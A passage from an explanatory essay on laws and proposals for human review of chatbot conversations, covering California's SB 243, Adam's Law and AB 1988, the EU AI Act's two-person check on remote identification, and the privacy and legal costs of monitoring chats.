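California's rules go further than terms of use, but they cover suicide and self-harm rather than financial or legal matters. They apply to companion chatbots, which the state defines as AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. This category can also include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *AB 1988* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

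California's SB 243, now in force, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. No person reviews the conversation in either case, and users can ignore both messages. A user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

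From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the reports will include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information. That number is even less informative than the non-confirmation rates that American health officials collected. It won't show how many people called the helpline or whether they were safer afterwards.

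Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An earlier version gave companies 12 hours to alert parents and applied only if the child's account was connected to a parent's, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*. OpenAI supported the law.

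OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and parental controls the following month. If its software finds signs that a teenager with a linked account is in acute distress, a small trained team looks at the case and can alert the parents. This step resembles human review, but the reviewers work for OpenAI and can't make the parents act.

### Pausing the chatbot until a human looks

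AB 1988, the proposed law that the committee analysed, comes closest to requiring human review of chatbot conversations. If a user made a credible statement about wanting to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot would first have to display a warning and crisis line details. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The moderator would follow the company's published policy, which could include restoring the chat, suspending the account or contacting other people or the authorities.

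The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the original bill did not provide for a moderator. The chatbot would have paused for 20 minutes and then continued. An amendment in April 2026 replaced the pause with a review.

The review would bind the chatbot but not the user, who could open another company's chatbot during the pause. It also wouldn't be independent, since the moderator would be an employee or agent of the company. The bill requires no clinical training and sets no deadline for the review, so somebody in distress at night could lose the only conversation they were having and wait hours for a moderator. The bill's stated justification is that pauses reduce impulsiveness, but it relies on research from crisis counselling, not on trials with chatbots.

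AB 1988 passed the Assembly, the lower house of California's legislature, but then seems to have stalled in the Senate. Its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, including the one listed as final.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a rule for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to policing, migration or border control where the check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027.

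The two people check the match separately, but both start from the AI's answer and look at the same images, so they may make the same mistake if the picture is blurred. Binding review still suits face matching better than most of what people ask a chatbot, because a face match has a correct answer that trained people can check.

| Measure | Status | Trigger | Who steps in | Whether it binds | Outcome data |
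|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral, SB 243 | In force | User expresses suicidal thoughts | Nobody, unless the user calls | No | Referral counts due from July 2027 |
| Break reminder, SB 243 | In force | Every three hours, for known minors | Nobody | No | None yet |
| Parental alert, Adam's Law | Signed September 2026 | Minor's threat of self-harm | A parent | No | None yet |
| Crisis pause, AB 1988 | Apparently stalled | Second crisis statement in 72 hours | The company's moderator | Yes, on the chatbot | None; reports would start in 2028 |
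| Two-person check, EU AI Act | Adopted, with a delay proposed | AI identifies a person at a distance | Two trained people | Yes | None yet |

None of these measures would have applied to Dela Torre's motion. None would apply to Denise either, because she is an adult, nobody is scanning her face, and a cheerful conversation about a restaurant contains no sign of crisis.

### Who gets to read the conversation

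A company can't pause a chat after a worrying statement unless it monitors every chat for such statements. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed AB 1988 unless the legislature amended it, partly because of the risk to users' privacy (CCIA (2026)). Its members would also have to pay for the moderators, but the privacy objection would be serious for any scheme that covered ordinary advice as well as crises.

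Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, and 0.076% of them, or 76,000, involve a severe risk of false beliefs, the same rate as in the study of Claude. Suppose also that its software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Moderators would have to read about 168,000 private conversations a day, and about 100,000 of those would involve no severe risk. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour days.

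Sharma and colleagues avoided this intrusion by using software to summarise large groups of conversations. The summaries can show a company or regulator which subjects cause the most trouble. They can't help a particular person before that person acts, because a reviewer would need to know who the person is and what they are about to do.

Users may also say less if they know a stranger might read the chat. Some would move to a chatbot that runs on their own computer, where no company can offer them a helpline. Some of the vulnerable users in the study described abuse or an unsafe home, and alerting the parents of a teenager in that situation could also put the teenager in more danger. Parental alerts need an exception for such cases, like the exception for trusted contacts suspected of theft.

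Monitoring can also create legal problems for the company. Kalish reports that Nippon argues OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's plans because it monitors conversations. If courts accept that argument, a company that looks for harmful advice and misses some could be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Companies might then monitor less unless the law required it.

For large financial decisions, a reviewer can avoid most of these problems by not reading the chat. Denise's pension provider knows the size of her transfer, so it could send her to a planner without knowing that she had used a chatbot. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage makes no transfer that could trigger a review, and the conversation is often the only record of the decision, so a reviewer would often have to read it. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of problems in conversations about relationships,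 so the people who may most need review would also find it the most intrusive.
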